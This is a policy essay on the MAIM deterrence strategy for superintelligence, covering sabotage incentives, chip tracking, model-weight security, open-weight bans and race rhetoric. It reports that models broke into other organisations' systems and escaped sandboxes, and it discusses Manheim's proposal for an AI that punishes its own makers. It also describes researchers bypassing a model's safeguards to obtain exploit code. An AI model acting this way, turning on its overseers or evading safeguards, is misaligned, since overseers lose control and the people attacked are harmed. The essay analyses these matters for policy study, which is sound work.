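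A finished set of dispersed and hardened datacentres could make a first strike pointless, as Mazarr hopes. But while a state is still building them, its rival can see that it will lose the chance to strike effectively, which in the earlier table is what makes it attack on poor evidence. An underground datacentre might take six to ten years to build, so one begun today would be under construction throughout the period in which OpenAI hopes to automate AI research. Copying models to other sites and arranging spare computing would be much faster. A government that accepts the RAND argument would be safer starting with those measures, because they shorten the period in which a rival may feel that it must act now or never.

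### Making the AI punish defectors

Under a proposal from October 2026, a future superintelligence would punish a state that broke an AI agreement, so no one would need to attack the state's datacentres. Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, suggests that countries and companies publicly agree that whoever gains an advantage by breaking an AI agreement should lose more than they gained. The superintelligence would probably have learned of this public agreement from its training data, and if it shared ordinary human ideas about treachery, it might refuse to reward its makers or might penalise them.

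This would address Fearon's problem of promises that nobody can enforce, without requiring states to agree on every rule in advance. The earlier racing example shows how strongly a government would have to believe in it to be deterred. In that example, controlled superintelligence was worth 100 to the state, and racing was worth 70 if nobody interfered. Suppose there is a chance *e* that the AI turns that gain of 100 into a loss of 100 for its makers while staying safe for everyone else. Racing is then worth 70 − 180*e*. If the state loses nothing by holding back, *e* has to be above about 39% to deter it.

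A government determined to win would try to make *e* as small as possible by training its AI to obey it and nobody else. Manheim thinks this would be self-defeating, because an AI that ignored broadly accepted commitments would not be trustworthy. That argument may persuade a cautious laboratory, but a military planner is more likely to worry about an AI that might side with foreigners against its own government, and to regard that as a loss of control. Manheim claims only that the agreement would shift incentives "at least marginally", and it would have the most effect on governments that already doubted they could make a superintelligence obey them.

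## Keeping dangerous AI from terrorists while leaving it open to rivals

Threats and promises can influence a government because it has something to lose. A terrorist group may have no datacentre to sabotage and no territory to defend, and Barnett and Scher point out that a suicide attacker is hard to punish. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore try to keep dangerous AI from such groups rather than change what the groups want. Governments already do this with enriched uranium and the ingredients of chemical weapons.

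A group that wanted AI to help it make a pathogen could train its own model, get a copy of someone else's, or trick a company's AI service into helping. Keeping track of AI chips would make it harder to train a model. Guarding a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, would make it harder to get a copy, because anyone who has the weights can run the model. Safeguards built into AI services would make them harder to trick.

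### Tracking the chips

Under the licensing system that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, anyone selling high-end AI chips would have to tell the government which chips they were selling, who was buying them and where they might go next. Firms with a good record could skip the licence if they reported every resale and move. Inspectors would visit datacentres to compare the chips on site with the declared inventory. A company whose chips turned up in the wrong hands could face fines, prosecution or a ban on further purchases. Officials would also check that firms had scrapped the chips they wrote off, so that nobody could quietly resell them.

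Changes to the chips' built-in software could help by leaving smugglers with fewer working chips, even if some smuggling continues. The location check described earlier could make a chip shut down if somebody moved it to a forbidden country. A chip could also need fresh cryptographic permission at regular intervals and stop working without it, much as Apple can disable a stolen iPhone.

This approach works best while dangerous models need a lot of chips. Suppose, purely for illustration, that training a model that could guide someone through making a pandemic pathogen takes 29,000 H100 chips for 100 days, and that better methods cut the computing needed by two thirds every year.

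| Years later | Chips needed for 100 days |
|---|---|
| 0 | 29,000 |
| 1 | 9,700 |
| 2 | 3,200 |
| 3 | 1,100 |
| 5 | 120 |

Inspectors should notice if 29,000 chips go missing, but they could easily overlook 120. Barnett and Scher think the computing power needed for dangerous abilities could plausibly start high and fall quickly. They add that existing chips may be enough for some dangerous work, so even halting chip production might come too late.

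Cheaper training is a bigger problem for nonproliferation than for deterrence. A rival government cares mostly about how far ahead the leader is, so a model from three years ago hardly worries it. A terrorist group only needs a model good enough to help with a pathogen, and it will still be good enough when better ones exist.

Small orders would then matter as much as large ones. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, sorted countries into tiers and exempted small purchases from licensing. The Trump administration promised to replace it. *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, an analysis by the law firm Jenner & Block, lists possibilities including stricter worldwide licensing, an end to the exemption for small purchases, and controls aimed at smuggling hotspots. Ending the exemption would do the most against terrorists, but it would also mean paperwork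 for every university that wanted a few chips.

### Guarding the weights

A model's weights are at risk from insiders as well as hackers. When a researcher visits family in a rival country, officials may refuse to let them leave until they hand over secrets. Other employees might leak a model because they believe that everyone should have access to the technology, or that AIs themselves should be free.

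Many of the measures that Hendrycks and colleagues suggest are ordinary office security, such as locking screens, closing the blinds during presentations and giving access to the weights only to people who need it. They also want the government to let companies vet applicants more thoroughly, and to warn them about people other developers have dismissed as security risks. A stranger idea is that companies announce, truthfully or not, that they have hidden backdoors in their weights. This might deter an army that wanted to run its command systems on a stolen model, but it would hardly deter a terrorist group that wanted laboratory instructions and could run the model offline.

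Hendrycks and colleagues compare three levels of security: standard corporate security, security against well-financed terrorists, and security against a top-priority operation by one of the strongest states. They recommend the second. The third would be slow and costly to reach, and it would raise the risk of escalation because MAIM depends on rivals being able to see and disrupt each other's projects.

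Security could in principle stop terrorists while leaving rival states able to attack, because some attacks, such as holding a researcher at the border, are possible only for governments. But the gap between the two kinds of attacker is narrow. The paper counts small pariah states as rogue actors and notes that North Korea has stolen billions through hacking. Security designed to stop terrorist groups might let North Korea take the model weights, and strengthening it enough to prevent that would also block many of the Chinese operations that MAIM relies on.

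Hendrycks and colleagues write that one unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone is enough to spy on most AI companies. A company can't leave such a flaw open to Chinese intelligence without leaving it open to anyone else who finds it. AI also gives weaker groups some of a state's hacking skill. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), its Claude Mythos 5 model can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. To keep out terrorists who have such tools, a developer will have to keep improving its defences, and may end up shutting out rival states as well.

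A developer could instead lock up the weights as tightly as possible while leaving its power supply exposed and letting inspectors in. To stop a project, a rival needs to know how far it has got and have some way to disrupt it, but doesn't need a copy of the model. This approach would protect against terrorists better than the middle level. The drawback for MAIM is that theft and secret tampering with a model are among the milder forms of sabotage it relies on. Without them, a rival would have to rely more on open attacks, which it is less likely to carry out.

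### Whether stolen weights stay with the thief

Hendrycks and colleagues worry less about a superpower stealing a model than about somebody publishing one, because terrorists are far more likely than a superpower to use it to make a bioweapon. A superpower that stole a model would also have good reason to keep it secret, since terrorists could use it against that superpower.

But every theft creates another copy that somebody can leak. Suppose each organisation holding a model has a 2% chance per year of leaking it. The chance of at least one leak within five years is about 10% with one holder and about 33% with four, if their risks are independent.

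Even powerful intelligence agencies lose their secrets. In 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the US National Security Agency. Within weeks, the WannaCry attack used one of them to disable computers around the world, including in British hospitals. The American government later blamed North Korea for the attack. A leaked AI model could spread in the same way, and sabotage could not reverse the leak.

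### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that this has benefits, including for safety research, but they want an international ban on releasing the weights of any model that matches an expert virologist. Users of an open-weight model can strip out its safeguards and retrain it on virology papers, and the developer can't see what they are doing. A sensible ban would need a margin of safety, because people may find ways to make a model more capable after its release, and one that tested just below the limit could later exceed it.

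A ban on publishing model weights would also need nearly every country to take part, because a single developer who publishes is enough to undo it. Under MAIM, by contrast, one determined rival may be enough to stop a project. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, notes that developers lose control once they publish the weights, and thinks export controls can help only at the right chokepoints. American law may be another obstacle. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, suggests it is uncertain whether such a ban would be lawful, because courts might treat weights as speech.

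Several developers still publish powerful models, including Mistral in France and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. It is unclear whether any open-weight model has exceeded the proposed limit on virology. But the best systems were near or above that limit in early 2025, so an open model more than a year behind the leaders could have reached it by now.

Tracking chips would do little to stop people from using such models. If a model has a trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) and its developer compresses each one to 4 bits, the model takes up 500 gigabytes. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, and a group could rent one instead of smuggling it.

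*Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) argues that the United States should require safety tests for Chinese models, as for any others. This requirement could protect American companies that build products on these models, but it would not stop a terrorist from downloading an untested model from a foreign website.

Barnett and Scher rate the risk of misuse as low in a world where threats of sabotage keep AI weak. But the risk depends on when the standoff begins. If it froze AI at the level of late 2026, people could keep using every model they had already downloaded.

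### Safeguards on AI services

A company that keeps its weights private can control how people use its model. It can train the model to refuse dangerous requests and use filters to check both the questions and the answers. It can also add what Hendrycks and colleagues call circuit breakers, which interrupt the model when its internal activity suggests it is working on a weapon. Customer checks would let a virologist with a good reason ask about pathogens while blocking the same questions from a new, anonymous account.

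These safeguards are much stronger together. If training, filters and customer checks each stop 90% of dangerous requests, and their failures are unrelated, only one dangerous request in 1,000 gets past all three. But someone who downloads the model faces no filters or customer checks, and can retrain it to stop refusing.

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to test these safeguards before release, partly because much of the knowledge about weapons of mass destruction is classified. They want the tests to be mandatory but oppose a full licensing system, since the best methods change every year and most agencies lack the expertise to keep up. They would instead have the law presume that a developer was partly responsible if somebody used its AI to cause a catastrophe.

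### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

The American government intervened much more abruptly in June 2026. President Trump had signed an executive order on 2 June to let the government vet the most advanced AI models for up to a month before release, though AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) notes that taking part would be voluntary. A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the public and had filters against hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was only for a small number of trusted organisations to use in defending their software.

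On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

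The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the flaws minor and said that the government's letter gave no details of its concern. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the government blamed Anthropic's handling of the problem, which a senior official said had damaged the government's trust.

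Anthropic tested other models and found that several weaker ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model it tried could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it also trained a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, though the filter also refused more harmless requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. According to the German broadcaster DW, the commerce secretary wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them proactively.

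The order was a poor measure against terrorism because it sorted people by nationality. It would have let an American extremist keep using Fable 5 while cutting off a foreign engineer protecting a hospital's network. The MAIM paper instead proposes checking who customers are and why they need access. Moonshot AI, the company behind Kimi, publishes its models' weights, so for nearly three weeks, while a guarded model was unavailable to the public, anyone could download an unguarded one with the ability that had caused the alarm.

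The government did have some reason to act quickly, because it could not be sure at first how much of Mythos 5's hacking ability the technique might unlock. The episode also shows the advantage of keeping weights private. Anthropic could withdraw its models within hours and repair the safeguards, which nobody could have done with a model that people had already downloaded.

Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are now drafting a common scale for judging such bypasses. It would rate each bypass on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. Amazon's finding would score very low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests are right.

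The rules for government testing are still unclear. An article in Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully make its review mandatory without authority from an existing or new statute. The administration reportedly finished its framework in August but did not publish it. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary in name only. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) says it was still uncertain by October which models the framework covered. Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls under President George W. Bush, told CyberScoop that the administration's AI policy showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking." Unpublished rules are especially unhelpful for nonproliferation because other governments can't adopt them.

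### Whether fear of terrorism can bring rivals together

No government wants terrorists to have a model that can design a pathogen, so rivals might cooperate on this even if they agreed on nothing else. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Nunn–Lugar programme, through which the United States helped Russia secure enriched uranium and chemical weapons that it could not properly guard after the Soviet Union collapsed. They hope that if Washington starts treating AI chips like uranium, it can persuade Beijing to do the same.

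Nunn–Lugar shows that a country may pay to make a former enemy's weapons safer. But Russia in the 1990s was short of money and wanted help with weapons it was often planning to scrap. It let the programme's main agreement expire in 2013, once it felt less need for American help. China is a strong competitor that wants more AI chips, and it would have to pay for much of the tracking itself.

A better precedent may be the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union both supported during the Cold War. Each had a large arsenal and gave up little by keeping the bomb from other countries. The United States and China would be in a similar position if both had powerful models and agreed not to publish the most dangerous ones.

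Chip tracking is a harder place to start. The MAIM paper's example of smuggling is a company in Singapore that secretly sends its chips to China. A system that catches such a company would help keep chips from terrorists, but it would also help the United States hold back Chinese AI, so Beijing is unlikely to welcome it. A ban on publishing expert-level virology models would not have this problem, though it would hurt Chinese companies more than American ones if they continued to rely on open releases.

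Such a ban would also need inspections. Hendrycks and colleagues model it on the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. Yet when they compare historical agreements, they rank the convention among the weak options and prefer the approach of the international agencies that inspect nuclear and chemical sites. Under the ban, inspectors could test a model before release without seeing how the developer trained it, which is much less intrusive than checking for a secret superintelligence project.

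Governments could do all this without adopting MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney, who expect mutual sabotage to fail, still think the nonproliferation measures are worth taking. The two parts of the strategy may even conflict, since a government that fears sabotage of its datacentres will be reluctant to tell its rival where all its chips are.

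## Whether the proposal discourages a race or advertises the prize

A government that thinks superintelligence would let its owner dominate everyone else has a reason to sabotage a rival's project, but also to build superintelligence first. Hendrycks and colleagues' proposal depends on governments believing this, because nobody would risk a war to stop a project that didn't matter. But a government could accept their claims about the power of superintelligence, ignore the rest, and conclude that it should hurry. On this "prize reading", a proposal meant to discourage a race could advertise what the winner would get.

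The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, published a similar objection to nuclear-style deterrence in January 2026. The article argues that nobody in a normal market would build a product with a 50% chance of exploding, but governments may think differently when the prize is "theoretically, the world." It describes a "suicide region" in which Washington and Beijing both understand that the technology is unsafe, but each is more afraid that the other will get it first.

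The case for racing and the case for sabotage share most of their assumptions. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum identify four assumptions behind the view that a state should race to AGI: somebody can build it soon, whoever controls it will gain a decisive advantage, a country's security depends on who controls it, and a rival is racing or soon will be. MAIM relies on the first three, applied to superintelligence. It doesn't require a rival to be racing already, but if there were no prospect of a rival racing, there would be nobody to deter.

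MAIM adds two reasons not to race. Rivals would probably sabotage the project, and its builders might lose control of the result. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't count MAIM as racing, since mutual deterrence would slow both sides down. That is fair if the deterrent works, but some governments may be persuaded that superintelligence is worth racing for and still doubt that rivals would sabotage them.

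### What each warning implies

Fear of domination and fear of lost control are both reasons for a state to sabotage a rival's project. But fear of domination is also a reason to build its own, because a weapon that its owner can control is worth having, and an army will want it more the more it frightens other countries. Fear of lost control is a reason not to build one, since there is no point in owning a system that nobody can control.

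The next table uses the earlier racing formula to show how much each belief matters. It varies the value of a controlled superintelligence (*V*), the chance of losing control (*c*) and the chance of sabotage (*m*). The harm from losing control stays at 200 and the harm from sabotage at 50.

| What the government believes | *V* | *c* | *m* | Value of racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original example | 100 | 10% | 70% | −14 |
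| The prize is twice as valuable | 200 | 10% | 70% | 13 |
| The prize is twice as valuable, but harder to control | 200 | 30% | 70% | −11 |
| The prize is no more valuable, but harder to control | 100 | 30% | 70% | −32 |
| The prize is twice as valuable, and the rival is more willing to attack | 200 | 10% | 80% | −8 |

A government that doubles its estimate of the prize switches from holding back to racing. With the larger prize, it holds back again only if it thinks its chance of losing control is above about 21%, so an estimate of 30% would be enough. The paper could therefore encourage or discourage a race, depending on which warning its readers believe.

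The prize reading leaves out the warnings' effect on rivals. A rival that reads the same warnings may decide that it can't let the project succeed. If this raises the chance of sabotage to 80%, as in the last row, the state holds back even though it wants superintelligence more than before.

This effect has a limit, however. In an earlier example, the rival had a 90% chance each of noticing the project, deciding to attack and succeeding, or 73% overall. Fear could make the rival certain to attack, but that would raise the overall chance only to 81%. Deterring a state that values superintelligence at 200 takes a 76% chance of sabotage, so 81% is enough. Deterring one that values it at 400 takes 87%, so the rival would also have to increase the harm sabotage does to that state from 50 to about 80. There is no similar limit on how much a government might value superintelligence.

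The table also leaves out what the state loses by holding back. If that loss is 20, as in an earlier example, the state should race even in the third row, where racing is worth −11. A government that values the prize more will also be more afraid of a rival winning it, so the warning about control has to outweigh both the desire and the fear.

Officials may also apply that warning only to other countries. Suppose American officials put the chance of losing control at 5% for an American project and 50% for a Chinese one. With *V* at 200 and a 70% chance of sabotage, racing is worth 19 to them, so they would race. The higher risk they see in the Chinese project would give them an extra reason to sabotage it.

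Even people who take the danger seriously may continue the race. In the September 2026 essay *We're all going to die?*, the political scientist Seva Gunitsky collects several estimates of the chance that AI will destroy humanity, including 10% to 20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and 10% to 25% from Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Gunitsky calls the percentages "insanely high" and points out that they measure how confident somebody feels, since there are no past cases to calculate from.

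Amodei's company is still one of the leading developers. If the harm from losing control were 2,000 rather than 200, a 10% chance of it would be reason enough to stop, even with *V* at 200 and no threat of sabotage. But a developer who expects somebody else to build superintelligence anyway may think stopping would achieve little. Governments could reason the same way, so a government may not stop even if it believes the warning about control.

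A government that believes the warning about losing control of AI also faces a military disadvantage. Gunitsky compares controlling AI to the problem of a ruler who fears a coup. Such rulers promote loyal officers over competent ones and divide the command of their armies, which makes the armies worse at fighting other countries. Safety measures similarly limit what an AI can do. A government that fears domination has a reason to resist those limits, and the MAIM paper argues that governments should keep in mind both that fear and the fear of losing control.

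### What the paper's language encourages

Some of the language in *Superintelligence Strategy* makes superintelligence sound worth having. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the advantage a state would gain from being the only one with superintelligence to the Conquistadors' advantage over the Aztecs. They describe superweapons that could overcome other countries' defences, call an intelligence recursion a "powerful lure", and write of what states might do "in pursuit of that prize". The Conquistador comparison is a warning about what happened to the Aztecs, but a government can just as easily imagine itself in the Conquistadors' position.

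The later defence of MAIM uses similar language. Hendrycks and Khoja write that sole access to superhuman AI scientists could bring "stunning battlefield advantages", and that superintelligence might let a state "obliterate its rivals and seize total geopolitical power." They also borrow Amodei's phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and specify that these would be military geniuses. A general who had never thought about superintelligence could read this as a reason for the army to acquire it.

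Other passages discourage racing. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a full-speed recursion to end in a loss of control, and they condemn accepting "double-digit" risks of this. They reject a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, and in their conclusion they try to shift the goal away from "winning the race".

Hendrycks and Schmidt write in TIME that Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin would not "stand idly by if a U.S. monopoly on power was imminent." An American reader learns from this sentence both the attraction, that a monopoly on power may be possible, and the threat, that China and Russia would try to stop it.

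Taken as a whole, Hendrycks and colleagues' paper does not encourage states to race. Readers who see it as an advertisement for the prize have to accept its premises and ignore its advice. But the paper makes this easier than it needed to, because its warning about losing control applies to a recursion run at full speed with the best safeguards of early 2025. An optimistic government could plan to go more slowly, or wait for better safeguards, and expect to win the prize safely.

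Hendrycks and Khoja even encourage part of this reasoning when they hope to steer a determined state towards less risky methods. This could prevent an accident, but they are also telling that state there may be a safer way to get what it wants.

Progress in AI safety has a similar drawback. In the table, cutting the chance of losing control from 30% to 10% raises the value of racing from −11 to 13. Better safety methods would make an accident less likely in any given project, but they could also persuade a cautious government to start a project of its own. Fear of losing control may therefore not restrain states forever, and a decisive weapon would become more attractive as it became easier to control.

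### The criticism of race talk

A government can believe that superintelligence would be decisive and still choose not to race. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, share this belief and assume that states are rational and put survival first. They argue that these assumptions, which might persuade the United States to race, also imply that a race would be extremely dangerous because it would increase the risk of war between great powers, of losing control of the AI, and of undermining liberal democracy.

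*The Manhattan Trap* appeared three months before the MAIM paper, so it is not a criticism of that paper. Hendrycks and colleagues knew at least one author of the earlier paper, Corin Katzke, whom they thank for contributing to a draft of theirs. Both papers argue that a race would be self-defeating, but MAIM adds the threat of sabotage to ensure that it would be.

Other critics think that talk of a race is itself part of the danger. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh made an early version of this case in their 2018 paper *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, which covered the risks of both race rhetoric and racing. In a 2025 paper, which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes at length, Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the story of a US-China race for global dominance began as "a fiction" and in important respects still is one. He finds that the people promoting its stronger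 versions are almost all in the West, and that many of them stand to gain from investments or lighter regulation. He writes that the race to AGI that does exist is mostly between American companies.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain how a false belief that states are racing could come true: a state that races may convince its rival that racing is necessary and that the two will never agree to stop. They did not think a race was under way in July 2025. Governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and developers were publishing the weights of many powerful models.

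MAIM could contribute to this process even without any sabotage. If Chinese officials learn that Americans are preparing to attack their datacentres to stop them from building superintelligence, they may become more cautious, as Hendrycks and colleagues hope. But they may also infer that the Americans know something about the value of superintelligence and that China should pay it more attention.

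RAND's 2025 case for an AI "marathon" disputes the belief in a decisive prize instead. Just Security's *Rethinking the Global AI Race* (2025), an article promoted by the think tank CNAS, similarly argues that comparisons with the Manhattan Project or the moon landing point countries towards the wrong goal, because AI has no clear endpoint. It argues that success depends on how well a country uses AI in its schools, factories and armed forces, so the United States won't beat China simply because OpenAI's models score higher than DeepSeek's on benchmarks.

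Both articles still describe a race, but a long one. If their view of AI is right, a government has little reason to rush towards superintelligence or to risk a war over it, so MAIM would be mostly unnecessary. But if an intelligence recursion could produce a decisive lead, a state that paced itself for a long race might lose to a rival that rushed.

*A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 Cairo Review essay by the technology analyst Paul Triolo, puts more of the blame for a winner-takes-all race on the belief in a decisive advantage. Triolo argues that uncertainty about who is ahead could lead governments to consider attacking datacentres, and that China might act against Taiwan if it thought American companies were close to AGI with the help of Taiwanese chips. He expects neither the United States nor China to let the other reach AGI first without some response.

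Hendrycks and colleagues predict something close to this, but they treat the belief as an accurate view of the technology that states will have to manage. Triolo treats the belief as a cause of the conflict and wants governments to talk, share safety work and publish more models. Which of them is right depends largely on whether superintelligence would be decisive.

Triolo also gives an example of officials adopting only part of a safety argument. Some AI safety researchers had proposed controlling access to computing power to prevent anyone from misusing advanced AI. By his account, this general concern narrowed to China in 2021 and 2022, and in October 2022 the United States introduced sweeping export controls on chips. Working with China on shared safety rules then became harder.

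This is probably the best precedent for the prize reading, though it is one critic's account of a policy he opposes. Triolo himself mentions another cause, which is that officials had separately become interested in "choke point technologies" (products that a rival needs and can't easily make). They may have restricted chips because this suited a policy they already wanted, and not because safety researchers had persuaded them.

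Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss MAIM by name, as does Mazarr, who calls it "useful and thought-provoking" but doesn't find its threat credible. Triolo, the Just Security article and RAND's marathon paper discuss race talk in general. The two kinds of criticism are more worrying together, because if the proposal persuades governments that superintelligence is decisive, and Mazarr is right that the threat won't persuade them to fear sabotage, they will have a reason to race and little to restrain them. If the chance of sabotage is 42%, as Delaney's estimates imply, doubling the prize raises the value of racing from about 20 to about 72.

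### Whether officials needed to be told

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that governments can work out the stakes for themselves. They write that many analysts in the American national security establishment already understand them, and that we should assume Chinese analysts are just as alert. If so, the MAIM paper revealed nothing new about the stakes and could only inform officials about the risks of a race they were already considering.

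Good evidence supports the American half of this reply. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for its Manhattan Project in November 2024, four months before the MAIM paper. In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had written that "the free world's very survival" would be at stake in the race to AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that his essay was reportedly influential in American policy circles.

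Biden administration officials seem to have thought in similar terms. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes a January 2025 article in which Axios journalists recalled that every private conversation with the president's top advisers came back to China. The advisers had other worries, including ethics and lost jobs, but calculated every risk "to keep China from beating us to the AI punch."

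For readers like these, MAIM may well discourage a race. Suppose an official already values superintelligence at 200, sees a 10% chance of losing control, and expects only a 30% chance of sabotage. Racing is then worth 97. If the MAIM paper persuades the official that the chance of sabotage is 70%, the value falls to 13. Racing is still worthwhile, but a much smaller drop in value would now change the decision, and the paper's warning about losing control might be enough. Hendrycks and Khoja likewise write that the threat "slows bids for dominance".

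There is less evidence that officials believed in superintelligence specifically. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think policymakers are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, because they have no experience of anything like it. Two of the three also wrote the earlier paper against racing, and here they cite MAIM only in footnotes. Their claim is compatible with what Axios reported, because an official who badly wants to beat China at AI may be thinking of better chips, more customers and smarter drones.

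Rendall and colleagues see good and bad in this complacency. Governments that don't believe in superintelligence may overlook the danger of losing control of it, but they are also less likely to start a preventive war. MAIM would end the complacency, because officials must believe in superintelligence before the threat of sabotage can deter them. Officials who think it is a fantasy have no reason to race for it or to sabotage anyone.

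Hendrycks and Khoja offer no direct evidence about Chinese analysts. In 2025, Triolo thought that officials in Beijing knew about the American idea of a decisive advantage but had probably not thought through its implications. As late as October 2026, Rendall and colleagues wrote that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence." Advertising the prize therefore risks less harm in Washington, where the race began before the proposal, than in Beijing, where the proposal might help to start one.

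### Which warning readers repeated

Press coverage and endorsements give some idea of what people took from the paper. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Statement on the Center for AI Safety’s Superintelligence Strategy paper* shows how supporters chose to present the plan, since the fund is the center's own political arm. The fund's director, Varun Krovi, urged policymakers to adopt the plan partly "to ensure U.S. leadership". The statement presents MAIM as an answer to the "aggressive pursuit of AI dominance". It mentions the difficulty of controlling AI in a separate sentence and doesn't connect the two.

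Daily Caller News Foundation's *Defense, Tech Leaders Warn AI Could Unleash A New Cold War*, which includes an interview with Hendrycks, is more balanced on this point. It explains that a state might lose control of its AI by rushing to get ahead, or might succeed and gain power over its rivals. But it describes the aim of the strategy's third part as an American lead, and ends that section by saying that "winning the AI race" is also about keeping the technological revolution stable. This is an odd summary of a paper that argues against thinking in terms of winning.

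Hendrycks told the Daily Caller News Foundation that national security officials had been receptive. He said they easily understood that an AI able to cure cancer could also create new plagues, and that an AI able to write software could also hack. These are warnings about what people could do with AI they control. An official who absorbed only these warnings would have learned that AI is a powerful weapon. Hendrycks may also have explained loss of control to them, but he didn't mention it among the things they easily understood.

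A reader can repeat the paper's warning about loss of control accurately and still want to be ahead in the race. In the Washington Examiner article *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war*, the economist Sebastien Laye quotes the warning that one state's loss of control would endanger every other state, and discusses it alongside *The Manhattan Trap*. Yet he firmly believes that the United States "can and should lead", with China close behind. He supports restraint and a new international understanding, but mainly after a transitional period, whichever country makes the first big breakthrough.

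Some readers focused on the threat of sabotage. The technology site Maginative opened its article *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* with this threat, saying that a country racing towards unchecked superintelligence could face cyber or physical attacks. The deterrent depends on people hearing this message, because it makes racing sound less likely to succeed. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, explains that under the theory, states that can detect and deter each other's attempts to build superintelligence might avoid building it for some time.

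The two messages are easily mixed, as in the Improve the News Foundation's news digest. Its summary of the case for MAIM praises the plan for tempering a dangerous race and ensuring that no single power rises unchecked, then warns that democracy will crumble if bad actors "get superintelligence first". A reader could use that warning to support either sabotage or a crash programme.

Almost all of these sources repeated that a bid for dominance would be dangerous, and none cited the paper in support of a Manhattan Project, so they don't show that readers mostly took it as advertising the prize. But the two that explained the danger of losing control also favoured American leadership, as did the Action Fund. Hendrycks and colleagues partly encouraged this by including competitiveness in their strategy. They meant that a country should stay strong while holding back from destabilising projects,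 a distinction that is easy to lose in a short article.

### Washington and Beijing since the proposal

The US government kept talking about winning after the MAIM paper came out. Four months later, in July 2025, the Trump administration published an AI Action Plan with "Winning the Race" in its title. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, the plan called it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win. The MAIM paper probably had little to do with this, since officials had talked about a race for years, but if it was meant to change how they talked, it had not done so.

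A clearer test of the warning about control came in September 2026, when it received far more attention than the MAIM paper had. Franzen (2026) recounts the events in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*. On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives." Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%. Days later Amodei called for laboratories and countries to cooperate on pacing the technology.

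Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's response from that month: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" He added that the United States was leading China and would continue to do so. He could hardly have missed the warnings about control, but he still talked about the prize. Franzen was not persuaded by the warnings either, and worries more about people using AI to oppress and kill other people. That fear is at least as compatible with wanting the right people to have AI first.

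Events may have more influence than any paper on which warning people believe. Amodei, for example, has changed his emphasis in both directions. Triolo quotes him warning in 2017 that a US-China race could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". By 2025, Triolo considered him a staunch supporter of winning that race. In September 2026 he was calling for international cooperation again, after models from OpenAI and his own company had broken into other organisations' systems.

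Chinese officials voiced both fears in the same month. According to Gunitsky, the minister of state security wrote that American AI posed serious risks to Chinese infrastructure, while the internet regulator warned about frontier models escaping their sandboxes. Neither was replying to MAIM. The minister's concern is closer to the fear that leads a country to sabotage its rivals, and the regulator's is closer to the fear that leads it to restrain its own developers. If different agencies hold these two fears, China's behaviour may depend on which agency the leadership listens to.

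The Chinese government does not seem to have published a response to MAIM, and Chinese experts do not seem to have published a substantial one. By mid-2026, the US and Chinese governments had not turned their shared worries into limits on AI. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, described two "barely controlled" races, one between companies and one between superpowers, and saw little sign of an arms control agreement.

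Gunitsky's essay suggests why the fear of losing control has had trouble competing. He describes the work of Nathan Sears, a political scientist who died in 2023, two years before the MAIM paper. Sears argued that treating a threat to all humanity as a national security matter can make the threat worse, and proposed "existential security" as a separate way of thinking about it. National security officials usually ask how their country compares with its rivals. If they ask that about superintelligence, they will naturally notice the part of the warning about who gets it first.

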